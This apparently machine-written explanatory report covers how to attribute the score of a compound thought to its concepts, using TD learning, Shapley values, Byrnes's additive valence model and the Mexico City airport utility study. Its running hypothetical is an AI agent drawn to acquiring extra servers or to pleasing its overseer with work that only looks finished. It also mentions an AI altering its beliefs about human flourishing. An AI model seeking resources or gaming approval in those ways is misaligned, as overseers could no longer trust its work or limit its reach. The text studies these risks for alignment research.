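# Attributing the valence of a compound thought to its component concepts

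## The question and the basic tools

Valence is the score an agent gives a thought. Attributing the valence of a compound thought means dividing that one score among the concepts that make up the thought. The problem arises wherever an agent compares options as wholes, as people and many AI systems do. For example, an AI agent might consider a plan that combines finishing its current task (T), acquiring extra servers (S) and pleasing its human overseer (P). The plan scores 9, more than any alternative, so the agent carries it out.

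An observer who sees only the 9 knows that the agent likes the plan, but not what it likes about it. This matters because an agent that likes the servers may go on collecting them after the task is over, while an agent that likes approval may settle for work that only looks finished. Giving each ingredient a share of the 9 could show what the agent likes, but whether the score can be sensibly divided this way depends on how it combines its parts.

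### Thoughts, and how an agent comes to score them

A *thought* is whatever an agent has in mind at a moment, such as a plan, a memory, or an imagined future. It consists of *concepts*, which are learned units such as "server" or "overseer". Concepts belong to the agent's *world model*, the part of the agent that represents how things are and predicts what will follow. A thought's *valence* is a single number for how attractive or aversive the agent finds it. The word has many meanings in psychology. This report uses it as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* does, to describe thoughts and not actions or situations.

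The number comes from a *critic*, or value function, a learned component that estimates how good a state, thought or plan is. *Reward* is the signal that comes from training or, in animals, from innate drives such as hunger. Reward arrives at a particular moment, while value is a forecast of all the reward still to come. Renting a server may bring an AI agent no immediate reward, but its critic may still score the idea highly because reward has usually followed.

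A critic improves through *prediction error*, the gap between what it forecast and what then happened. In temporal-difference learning, the best-known method of this kind, each forecast moves toward the one that comes just after it:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × (r + γ × V(next) − V(now))

V(now) is the critic's score for the present state, r is the reward, and V(next) is the critic's score for the next state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the critic scores the present state at 4, and the agent then acts, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state scored at 7. With no discounting (γ = 1), the error is 1 + 7 − 4 = 4, and a step size of one half raises the estimate for the present state from 4 to 6. The reward contributed only 1 to the error, and the rise in the critic's score contributed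 the other 3. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that a sudden rise in value means the earlier states were undervalued, to the extent that the rise was predictable.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced this method in the 1980s, building on models of animal conditioning, and neuroscientists later found something like it in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the key experiment, in which 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more for an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to come, and no differently for a fully expected reward. The idea that the brain has a critic is a good working hypothesis, but some dopamine neurons follow other patterns, and dopamine release in one brain region ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully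 predicts, which the classical model does not allow.

In any critic that learns this way, prediction errors correct the scores of things the agent has met. The critic also scores plans that are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in training, but no error has ever corrected those scores.

### Learning credit and attribution

Deciding which concepts should gain value when a reward arrives is a form of *credit assignment*, a term that covers a family of problems. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Their survey covers credit across time, but not credit among the parameters of a neural network or among cooperating agents. They also complain that the field rarely defines credit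 mathematically or explains how it differs from an estimate of an action's value. Outside machine learning, a forum post, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, applies the term to elections, pay and legal fault.

*Attribution* is the separate problem of finding which concepts account for the critic's current score, with no learning involved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature, and measures those contributions against a *baseline*, a reference input that represents an unremarkable case.

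A small example shows the difference between the two problems. A critic holds one weight for each concept and scores a plan by adding up the weights of the concepts in it. All weights start at zero. The agent finishes a task, the overseer is pleased, and a reward of 4 arrives. The critic predicted 0, so the error is 4. With a step size of one quarter, the weights of T and P, the concepts that were present, each rise to 1, while the weight of S, which was absent, stays at 0. The next time the same thing happens, the critic predicts 2, the error is 2, and the weights of T and P rise to 1.5. With further repetition, they settle at 2 each.

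Now suppose that only the finished task produced the reward, and the overseer's pleasure merely accompanied it. Learning has then given half the credit to the wrong concept. An observer who attributes the score of 4 will report 2 for the task and 2 for the overseer's pleasure. This correctly describes how the critic scores the thought, even though the critic is wrong about what produced the reward. If the agent finds a way to please the overseer without finishing the task, it will be attracted to that plan, at least until further prediction errors reduce the weight on the overseer's pleasure.

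Conversely, a critic can learn sensible scores that an observer then divides badly among the concepts. In the plan with the servers, none of the critic's weights are wrong, but the score is still hard to divide.

### Three ways to divide a score of 9

Let the critic score plans by the rule

score = 2T + P + 6TS

where each letter is 1 if the plan contains that concept and 0 if it does not. The task is worth 2 and the overseer's pleasure is worth 1. The last term is there because extra servers make a finished task much better and lie idle without one. A real critic is a neural network and nobody can read such terms off it, but an observer can feed it every version of the plan and write down the scores.

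| Concepts in the plan | Score |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| T | 2 |
| S | 0 |
| P | 1 |
| T and S | 8 |
| T and P | 3 |
| S and P | 1 |
| T, S and P | 9 |

The simplest method is to score each concept alone. The task scores 2, the servers 0 and the overseer 1. These add up to 3, which leaves two thirds of the compound thought's score unexplained.

The other obvious method, *ablation*, is to remove one part, score the result again, and treat the drop as that part's contribution. Without the task the plan scores 1, a drop of 8. Without the servers it scores 3, a drop of 6. Without the overseer it scores 8, a drop of 1. These contributions add up to 15, although the whole plan scores only 9. The 6 points from the last term exist only when the task and the servers are both present, so removing either one loses all 6, and ablation counts them in both contributions.

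Most methods in use are related to these. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee found that 26 existing explanation methods work by removing parts, and differ in how they remove a part, which quantity they measure, and how they summarize the effect. In the example, removing a concept is defined as setting its letter to 0. With a real thought, it is much less clear what plan remains once the concept of servers is removed.

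One way to make the drops add up is to remove the concepts one after another without putting them back. Removing the servers first gives a drop of 6, then removing the task gives a drop of 2 and removing the overseer a drop of 1, for a total of 9. But if we remove the task first, the drop is 8, and removing the servers next gives no drop. The total is still 9, but the servers' share has gone from 6 to 0 because of an arbitrary choice of order.

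Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to average over all the orders. He was working on a question in game theory about how players should divide a payoff they earn together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a bill needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do it alone, so all three have equal voting power, and the Shapley value of each is one third.

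The plan's three concepts can be added one at a time in six possible orders. In the three orders where the task comes before the servers, the task adds 2 to the valence and the servers add 6. In the other three, the servers add 0 and the task adds 8. The overseer adds 1 in every order. Averaged over the six orders, the task adds 5, the servers 3 and the overseer 1, for a total of 9.

The general formula for the share of a part i, out of n parts, is

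φ(i) = Σ ( |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(C with i) − v(C) )

The sum runs over every set C of the other parts, |C| is the number of parts in C, and v(C) is the score with only those parts present. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i in a random order. With three concepts, it is 1/3 when C is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when C contains just one. For the servers, this gives 1/3 × 0 (C is empty) + 1/6 × 6 (C contains only the task) + 1/6 × 0 (C contains only the overseer) + 1/3 × 6 (C contains both) = 3.

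| Method | T | S | P | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each concept alone | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Each concept removed from the full plan | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

### Why Shapley's rule, and what it costs

The usual defense of Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full score minus the score of nothing.
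- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- Null: a part that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, each part's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

The example shows why only one rule satisfies the axioms. By linearity, the observer may divide 2T, P and 6TS separately and add up the results. In 2T the servers and the overseer change nothing, so by the null axiom they get nothing, and by efficiency the task gets 2. In the same way, the overseer gets all of P. In 6TS the overseer gets nothing, and the task and the servers are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 3 each. The task therefore gets 2 + 3 = 5 in total. As Sarpong and Commey explain, any table of scores breaks down into all-or-nothing pieces like these, so the same steps determine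 the answer in every case.

The null axiom does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues remark in passing that it does. Splitting every total equally among the parts is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it would give the color of the server racks the same share as the task. The null axiom rules this out by giving no share to a part that contributes nothing.

Some plausible rules fail on this point. One is to credit a concept with the average score of all the plans that contain it, which is how RISE, a method for explaining image classifiers, works. The overseer appears in four plans, with scores 1, 3, 1 and 9, so its credit would be 3.5, although it never adds more than 1 to any plan's score. The extra credit comes from the other concepts in those plans. Gevaert and Saeys call this freeloading in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*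 (2024). In their three-player game, a player who always adds exactly 1 gets more credit whenever a teammate becomes more productive.

However, the axioms impose a convention for dividing points that parts earn jointly. Efficiency requires every point to be assigned to a single part, including points that only a pair can earn. Symmetry then requires an even split of the 6 joint points. Nothing in the eight scores shows that 3 of those points belong to the servers.

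Another drawback of exact Shapley values is that they need a score for every combination of concepts, which is 8 for three concepts and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty concepts. Beyond that, researchers approximate the values by sampling arrival orders at random. One-at-a-time removal needs only one extra score per concept, which is a large part of its appeal.

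### Measuring the interaction

Instead of forcing the 6 points into individual shares, an observer can measure them directly. The *interaction* of two parts is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the task and the servers, with nothing else in the plan, it is

v(TS) − v(T) − v(S) + v(none) = 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6

The same sum is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the task and the overseer, and 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the servers and the overseer. A positive result means that the parts reinforce each other, and a negative result means that they interfere with each other or are redundant. Two spare keys to the same door have a negative interaction, because the second adds almost nothing once you have the first.

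The interaction of two parts can depend on which others are present, so a thorough observer repeats the calculation with different ones. With the overseer in the plan throughout, the interaction of the task and the servers is 9 − 3 − 1 + 1, which is 6 again. When the results differ, one can average them. The Shapley interaction index, which *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) credits to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999, is a weighted average of this kind.

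A score is *additive* when it is a sum of separate contributions, one for each part, so that every interaction is zero. Without its last term, the critic's rule would be 2T + P, and all three methods in the table would return 2, 0 and 1. Disagreement between the methods is therefore a quick warning sign of interactions. In the example, the removal figure exceeds the alone figure by 6 for the task, by 6 for the servers and by 0 for the overseer, which suggests that the task and the servers interact. The test can miss interactions, because a part's positive interaction with one partner may cancel its negative interaction with another.

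The shares also depend on the baseline, which so far has been an empty plan. If the observer instead compares the full plan with "just do the task", which scores 2, the servers get 6 of the 7 points to be explained, the overseer gets 1 and the task gets none. If the baseline is an agent that already has the servers but nothing to do with them, which scores 0, the task gets 8 points, the overseer 1 and the servers none. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with a score that is the product of two features, each equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets one half, both under Shapley's rule and under integrated gradients, a method that follows the slope of the score from baseline to input. From a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives the first feature nothing and the second everything, although the model and its prediction are the same.

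Such differences also appear outside toy cases. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What "the agent wants servers" could mean

The observer now has three numbers for the servers: 0, 3 and 6. If wanting servers means being attracted to them when nothing else is in view, the agent does not want them. If it means being willing to give up points for them during a task, the agent wants them a good deal, since it would give up anything less than 6 points to keep them in the plan. A safety test that offered the agent idle servers would correctly show complete indifference, but that result would be badly misleading about how much the agent values servers when it has a task.

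Adding servers to a plan raises its score by either 0 or 6, so the 3 doesn't correspond to any choice the agent could face among these plans. It is a reasonable share of the total, but it predicts the agent's behavior poorly.

No other single value for each concept would do better. The agent values a pleased overseer alone at 1 and servers alone at 0, so it prefers the overseer. When the task is added to both plans, it values the plan with servers at 8 and the plan with the overseer at 3, so it prefers the servers. If each concept had a fixed value, the overseer's would have to be higher to explain the first preference and lower to explain the second. The accurate report is that the agent wants servers when it has a task to use them on.

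Even that doesn't explain why the 6 is there. The critic may have learned that servers speed up tasks, in which case they have *instrumental value*, the value a thing has only because of what it leads to. Or servers and finished tasks may have occurred together so often in training that the critic now scores the combination highly for its own sake, which would be *terminal value*. Both kinds of agent produce the same eight scores, so every method above gives the same result for both. To tell them apart, an observer has to change what the agent believes, for instance by letting it learn that the servers no longer help, and see whether the 6 goes away.

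The cases that follow start with a theory of brain-like AI that treats valence as additive, then cover decision analysis and experiments on animals and people. The rest concern trained game-playing agents and language models, where researchers have to find out whether the critic contains anything like the 6TS term.

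## Steven Byrnes's additive model of thoughts

Steven Byrnes proposes in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), part of which he rewrote in June 2026, that a thought consists of many small pieces and that its valence is roughly a weighted sum over them. If he is right, the critic itself contains nothing like the 6TS term. Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet and which would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. His theory is therefore primarily about people and applies to AI systems by extension.

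In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain generates thoughts and another part scores them. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and, if it is a plan the person can act on now, usually leads to action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

### A weighted sum over concepts

Byrnes's example is the thought of a teddy bear on your bed. Its valence combines your valence for that particular bear, for teddy bears in general, for things on your bed and for fuzzy things. How much each of these counts depends on what you are paying attention to and which comparisons come to mind. As a formula,

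valence = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where each w is the valence a person has learned for one concept, and each a is how active that concept is in the present thought.

The activations reflect the world model's predictions. Suppose you plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside. According to Byrnes, the critic has a positive weight on "me eating candy" and no information about locks. If the world model predicts candy soon and with near certainty, the candy concept is strongly active. If the plan looks doubtful or would take six hours, the concept is only weakly active. Sensible plans can therefore score well even though the critic only adds up weighted activations.

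An additive critic can give the same scores as the agent that was choosing among eight plans involving a task, some servers and an overseer. Suppose its weights are 8 for "the task gets finished", 1 for "the overseer is pleased" and 0 for servers. If a plan includes the task but no extra servers, the agent doubts that it will finish the task, so the first concept is active at only 0.25 and adds 2 points. With servers, the concept is fully active and adds 8. An observer who compares the plans would still measure an interaction of 6 between the task and the servers, but that interaction comes from the world model's predictions. Interactions in an agent's choices therefore don't refute Byrnes's claim that the critic is additive.

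Attention also affects the activations. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes describes having mixed feelings about the gym. Going there appeals to him when he thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and puts him off when he thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly. Each of these thoughts has a definite valence, but "going to the gym" has none. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he makes the same point about a paper in which Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue against economic values in the brain. He agrees that "eating this sandwich" has no single reward prediction, because people can think about the sandwich in many ways and in many moods.

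Choices can be circular if attention shifts with the comparison. Byrnes imagines a prize winner offered two of three prizes: five lovely plates, five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are merely OK. Some people would choose the fifteen plates over the five lovely ones because there are more of them. They would choose the five OK plates over the fifteen because they would notice average quality, and they would choose the five lovely plates over the OK ones. No fixed score for each prize could produce all three choices. Byrnes knows of no experiment that has tried exactly this, though he thinks related experiments make it plausible.

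Byrnes sometimes describes a thought's valence as a sum of its concepts' valences and sometimes as a weighted average, and the difference matters for attribution. Adding a mildly pleasant concept always raises a sum but can lower an average. If candy has a valence of 6 and a sticker has a valence of 2, a thought split equally between them averages 4. An observer who removed the sticker would see the valence rise to 6 and wrongly conclude that the person dislikes stickers. If people have limited attention to spread over a thought, its valence will behave at least partly like an average.

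### How concepts get their valence

Byrnes traces all valence back to *innate drives*, circuits specified by the genome that, for example, mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Goals differ from drives because they consist of learned concepts. The concepts in a goal such as getting out of debt have valence only because learning connected them, often through many steps, to something a drive responds to.

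The basic rule is that whatever thought is active when the drive responds gets the credit. The rule is crude. If you win a prize, your brain may credit your hard work or your lucky underwear, depending on what you have in mind. Byrnes adds several qualifications:

- Some concepts can get credit only for some outcomes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel nauseous at a taste that comes before an illness, but they don't easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests that the circuit predicting nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sound.
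- Timing matters. If someone punches you in the back while you are thinking about last night's TV show, your brain has to turn its attention to the punch before it assigns credit, or you will come to dread the show. Byrnes thinks that it mostly manages this. Nausea is a special case, because the blame falls on whatever the animal tasted a few hours earlier.
- Credit assignment works by "finders keepers". Once some concept predicts the outcome, there is no error left, so concepts that turn up later get nothing.

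A numerical example illustrates the last of these. An agent that always gets its reward of 4 for a finished task and a pleased overseer together ends up, as before, with a weight of 2 on each. If it instead learns first from tasks alone, the task's weight reaches 4. When the overseer later joins in, the prediction is already correct, so the overseer's weight stays at 0. Byrnes links this to *blocking*, an effect known from animal experiments. Both agents score the combined thought at 4, but their weights show that only the first is drawn to approval.

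Concepts also pick up valence from each other. If one thought often leads straight to another, learning pulls the valence of the earlier thought toward that of the later one, even if nothing happens in the outside world. Suppose keeping the resolution has a valence of 3, the cold, loud gym has a valence of −2, and the person keeps switching between the two thoughts. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, the first switch lowers the resolution from 3 to 2.5, and the switch back raises the gym from −2 to −1.55. Unless a drive intervenes, the gap between them shrinks from 5 to about 0.6 after ten round trips.

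### Enemies and traffic

One objection is that adding up concepts gives the wrong answer for thoughts about opposing or getting rid of something. If you hate an enemy, the concept of that enemy has negative valence, but you enjoy the thought of the enemy's defeat, and the more you hate the enemy, the more you enjoy it. Byrnes points out that such cases are easy to construct. For any X you dislike, you will probably like the thoughts "X is about to end" and "X is false", although both activate the concept of X.

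The answer Byrnes gave in June 2026 depends on a distinction between two signals. The *valence guess* is the critic's output, a learned estimate of upcoming valence. The *actual valence* is the signal that determines whether the thought stays in mind. Most of the time no drive is responding, so the brain uses the guess as the actual valence. When a drive does respond, it overrides the guess. If you are cold and go upstairs for a sweater, only the guess keeps you going during the thirty-second walk. When you put on the sweater, the warmth triggers an innate response, and the critic learns from any difference between that response and its guess. Byrnes treats this as an on-off switch but expects that real brains blend the two signals.

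Byrnes claims that only the valence guess is roughly linear. When a drive overrides the guess, he writes, "all bets are off", and the valence depends on how that drive works. He thinks innate social drives explain why people enjoy an enemy's defeat.

This makes the claim much easier to defend, but it also makes the weights less informative. Suppose that innate drives set the actual valence of the enemy at −3, defeat at −2, and the enemy's defeat at +4, and that the critic learns from these values with only the concepts "enemy" and "defeat". If the three thoughts come up equally often, the weights settle around 0 for the enemy and 1 for defeat. The critic's guess is then 3 points too high for each concept alone and 3 points too low for the combination, so the errors affecting each weight cancel on average and the weights stay where they are. An observer who read the weights would conclude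 that the person doesn't mind the enemy. The critic can match all three values only if the world model supplies a separate concept, "my enemy's defeat", with a weight of 9 to add to the −3 and the −2.

Byrnes's other counterexample is planning to avoid traffic, where a thought about something bad is attractive because the bad thing will be absent. He suggests that a person with this plan mostly imagines driving on clear roads, so the plan's appeal needs no special explanation. In other cases, the person may alternate between picturing a traffic jam, which causes anxiety, and realizing that it won't happen, which brings relief. He suspects that innate drives produce the relief but isn't sure of the details.

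The idea about clear roads could be tested, at least in an AI system whose concepts an observer can identify. If it is right, the concept of traffic should be nearly inactive while the agent plans to avoid traffic. The broader claim that the guess is linear is harder to assess. Byrnes says he has strong neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons to believe it, but the post doesn't set them out, and he leaves out some aspects of the answer because he thinks they might be dangerous to publish.

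### Which concepts are the true pieces?

The post also contains an older answer to the puzzle about enemies, which treats "the enemy as the subject of my righteous indignation" as a separate concept with positive valence, even though the plain concept of the enemy has negative valence. One reader objected in the comments that Byrnes was constructing new concepts after the fact to make the linear model fit, and had given little reason to expect that suitable ones would always exist. The reader also asked how a privileged set of concepts arises in a given person. Another commenter suggested that the brain might simply learn that "I will fight X" becomes more attractive as X becomes less attractive, without adding up the valences of concepts.

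Byrnes conceded in his reply to the first reader that the reader had every right to be skeptical, since he had deliberately not justified the claim. He said that the rest of the series hardly relies on it, except for a discussion of brainstorming, where he bet that a weaker claim would be enough, such as valence being approximately linear under certain circumstances. He declined to go further until someone else publishes a correct model of how the cortex represents concepts, because he would rather such a model came out later than sooner.

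I think the objection is correct as far as it goes.

The claim that the critic is linear in concepts has content only if someone can identify the concepts without looking at the scores. Otherwise, one can keep adding all-or-nothing concepts until their weighted sum reproduces any table of scores, so every possible critic counts as linear.

If the valence guess is linear and an observer knows the concepts, the observer can attribute valence by reading off the weights. Each concept contributes its weight times its activation, whichever attribution method the observer uses.

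If the observer has to guess the concepts, several divisions can fit equally well. Suppose one critic has a weight of 8 on getting the task finished, 1 on pleasing the overseer and 0 on servers. Another has a weight of 2 on working on the task, 6 on servers, 1 on the overseer and −6 on "idle servers". Both critics are linear and give the same scores to all eight plans, but the first gives no value to servers themselves, while the second gives a high value to any servers in use. The observer needs a new case to tell them apart. If the agent learns that the servers will be busy but won't help with the task, the first critic's score for the task with servers drops from 8 to 2, while the second's stays at 8.

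Byrnes's own theory makes it unlikely that the concepts are fixed in advance. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he argues that the brain forms concepts by clustering similar things, using valence as one of the dimensions. People therefore draw the boundaries of their concepts partly according to what they like. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific economic policies, although "capitalism" has positive valence for Byrnes and strongly negative valence for the friend. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out.

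The score can also be divided by drive instead of by concept. Byrnes suggests that a brain-like AI could have a separate critic for each of its drives, such as curiosity or following norms. If the total reward is the sum of the rewards from these drives, the total value is also a sum, and an observer can read off how much each drive contributes to a plan's appeal. This works even if the observer doesn't know what the plan is about, or if many steps of learning separate the plan from the drive. However, it doesn't show which concept in the plan is responsible. It also depends on the critics forecasting their rewards correctly, and Byrnes regards ensuring that in a very powerful AI as essentially an unsolved part of the alignment problem.

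### Why a concept's valence is a heuristic

When a thought is a concrete plan, Byrnes treats its valence as a hasty judgment that the plan is good or bad. If a concept such as "religion" has positive valence for you, that means only that a plan or possible future looks better to you at first glance the more it involves religion or resembles things that do. Byrnes doesn't think a concept's valence is a judgment about anything in particular. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket he once bought at a Vatican gift shop, and probably no one would, on reflection, approve or disapprove of all of it.

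Byrnes recommends asking about specifics rather than getting rid of such heuristics, because the brain needs some way to evaluate new plans. He expects this habit to weaken the valence of broad concepts over time and strengthen the valence of narrow ones.

A positive weight on "servers" would therefore mean that servers make plans look better to the agent, but not that servers are one of its goals. The weight also wouldn't be enough to tell whether the agent values servers for their own sake or for what they lead to. Byrnes withdrew an earlier passage on that distinction in January 2026.

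Asking the agent what it wants may not help either. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of smoking is attractive when the smoker thinks about the sensations, and unattractive when the smoker imagines how smoking looks to others. Saying "I'm going to quit" is itself an action, and a smoker who says it is thinking mostly about how it reflects on them. The sensations of smoking have little weight in that thought, so the smoker can sincerely announce the plan and then light a cigarette.

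### Setting valence by hand

If a thought's valence is a sum over its concepts, engineers might be able to choose what an AI wants by editing the weights. Byrnes proposed a version of this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) (AGI is artificial general intelligence and RL is reinforcement learning). Engineers would find the pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing" in the AI's world model and give it a very high valence.

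One worry is that the AI would then change itself to falsely believe that humans are flourishing. Byrnes answers that someone who loves the moon would not respond to a threat to blow it up by making themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge that plan by their present values and find it bad. A reader pointed out that humans fail to reject such plans all the time.

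It's harder to be sure that the engineers have found the right concept. The pattern they pick might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or a YouTube video of someone saying them. Even the right concept won't clearly cover every case, both because the AI keeps learning and because it may think of plans unlike any it has met before. In those edge cases, what the AI wants will depend on how the concept happens to apply.

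Further learning may also undo the edit. Byrnes says that the critic never stops adjusting to the drives. In his example, a woman who has always loved jazz becomes depressed, plays some jazz, gets no pleasure from it, and learns that it isn't worth turning on, at least in this mood. A weight that engineers set by hand for a concept would likewise shrink if no drive ever supported it, and in the meantime some of the concept's valence would spread to thoughts that tend to come just before it. Engineers could stop the learning, but then the critic could not adapt to new situations.

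At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that his main concern about this type of plan was that it clashes with continuous learning, unfamiliar situations and the stretching of concepts to new cases. His alternative is to build something like human social instincts into the AI's reward function and let it learn its own valences from there. He worries that those instincts may produce good behavior only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives among humans of roughly equal power. He thinks both approaches have severe problems, and he has no better idea.

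## The Mexico City airport and the conditions for splitting a total into parts

Byrnes treats the brain's valence guess as a weighted sum, but he gives no procedure for checking this from the outside. Decision analysts, who help people choose among options that differ in several respects, worked out such procedures in the 1960s and 1970s. They first name the parts as measurable attributes, such as cost or travel time, and then ask a person about choices. From the answers, they can tell whether a sum can represent the person's preferences and, if not, which formula fits better.

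### Six attributes of an airport

In 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. The city had grown around the existing airport. According to Sandford Borins, the ministry wanted to close it and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometers to the north. The decision scientist Howard Raiffa, with Ralph Keeney and Richard de Neufville, spent 50 man-days on the problem as consultants (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993, *Airport Development for Mexico City*).

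Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, compared strategies for the Mexico City airport on cost, capacity, access time, safety, social disruption and noise. The consultants needed one number for each combination of these, so they assessed a *utility function* for Mexico's Director of Airports. Like valence, utility is a single score for a whole option, and the person prefers options with higher scores. Utility must also be scaled so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility.

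The scores run from 0, for a site with the worst level of every attribute, to 1, for a site with the best. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions* (Sicherman, 1975) gives the ranges and a constant for each attribute. The constant is the utility of a site with the best level of that attribute and the worst level of the other five.

| Attribute | Worst | Best | Constant |
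| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, in millions of pesos | 4,000 | 500 | 0.48 |
| Capacity in 1975, 1985 and 1995, in flights per hour | 50, 80, 100 | 130, 200, 250 | 0.60 |
| Access time, in minutes | 90 | 12 | 0.10 |
| People killed or badly hurt per accident | 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.18 |
| People exposed to loud noise, probably in thousands | 1,500 | 2 | 0.18 |

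Borins reports that Raiffa advised upgrading the existing airport before committing irrevocably to Zumpango. Keeney (1975) writes in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations, though he is unsure how much it affected the final decision.

### Testing whether attributes are independent

The six constants add up to 1.89. A perfect site should score 1, so the formula cannot be a plain sum. The consultants could still use a simple formula because the director's preferences met two conditions defined in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975).

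A pair of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if the trade-off between the two doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. To test cost and capacity, an analyst fixes the other four attributes at poor levels and asks how much extra cost the director would accept for a given gain in capacity. The analyst then moves the other four to good levels and asks again. The pair passes if the answer is the same at all levels of the other four.

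*Utility independence* concerns gambles over one attribute. In Sicherman's version of the airport problem, the director considers a guaranteed access time of 62 minutes as good as an even chance of 12 or 90 minutes. The average of 12 and 90 is 51, so the director would accept 11 minutes more than the average to avoid the gamble. If the equivalent guaranteed time stays at 62 minutes when safety, noise and the other attributes change, and the same holds for every other gamble over access time, then access time is utility independent of the other attributes.

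Keeney proved that utility over three or more attributes is either a weighted sum or a particular kind of product if one attribute is utility independent of the rest and every pair containing that attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. For the airport, this means five conditions on pairs and one on gambles. Keeney (1974) points out that each condition involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble over one, so decision makers can reasonably be expected to judge whether it holds. Keeney and Sicherman report that the consultants verified the assumptions before assessing the constants.

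Other problems fail the test. Sicherman describes a computer that many people share over terminals, judged by the percentage of login attempts that succeed, the response time for trivial requests and the response time for heavy computation. A user might accept slower heavy computation in exchange for easier logins, but how much slower may depend on the response time for trivial requests, because easier logins hardly help if every small request is very slow.

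### Where the product comes from

The derivation is easiest to follow with two attributes. For a doctoral dissertation, Keeney assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The attributes were shortage, the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have, and outdating, the percentage of blood that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days. Keeney found that each attribute was utility independent of the other.

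Let u₁ be the nurse's utility for shortage alone and u₂ the utility for outdating alone, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. The nurse ranks gambles over shortage the same way at every level of outdating, so at each level of outdating, total utility must be a straight-line function of u₁. By the same argument, total utility is a straight-line function of u₂ at each level of shortage. A function with both properties is fixed by its values at the four extreme combinations:

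u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The constants k₁ and k₂ are the utilities of having only shortage or only outdating at its best. The last term ensures that having both at their best gives 1. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, this term disappears and the utility is a weighted sum. Otherwise, we can define K so that K × k₁ × k₂ equals 1 − k₁ − k₂, and the formula becomes

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)

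The airport's formula has the same structure, with six factors instead of two:

1 + Ku = Π(1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ)

where Π means that the factors for all six attributes are multiplied together. Setting every uᵢ and u to 1 gives an equation for K, and the airport's constants yield K = −0.877. If we multiply out the product, the six separate terms kᵢuᵢ appear first, followed by a term K·kᵢ·kⱼ·uᵢ·uⱼ for each pair and then terms for larger groups. All the interactions therefore depend on the single number K.

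The independence conditions keep the number of constants small, and a more general formula needs more. Yntema and Klem, whose study Keeney summarizes, asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula had a separate constant for each combination, or eight for three attributes. The same approach would have required 64 for the airport.

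### How the director's constants were measured

The consultants could obtain each constant with one question. For capacity, they would ask the director to compare a guaranteed site, with the best capacity and the worst of everything else, to a gamble that gives a site perfect in every respect with probability p and otherwise the worst possible site. The director would name the p that made the two equally good. The gamble's average utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so this p is the constant, which was 0.60 for capacity.

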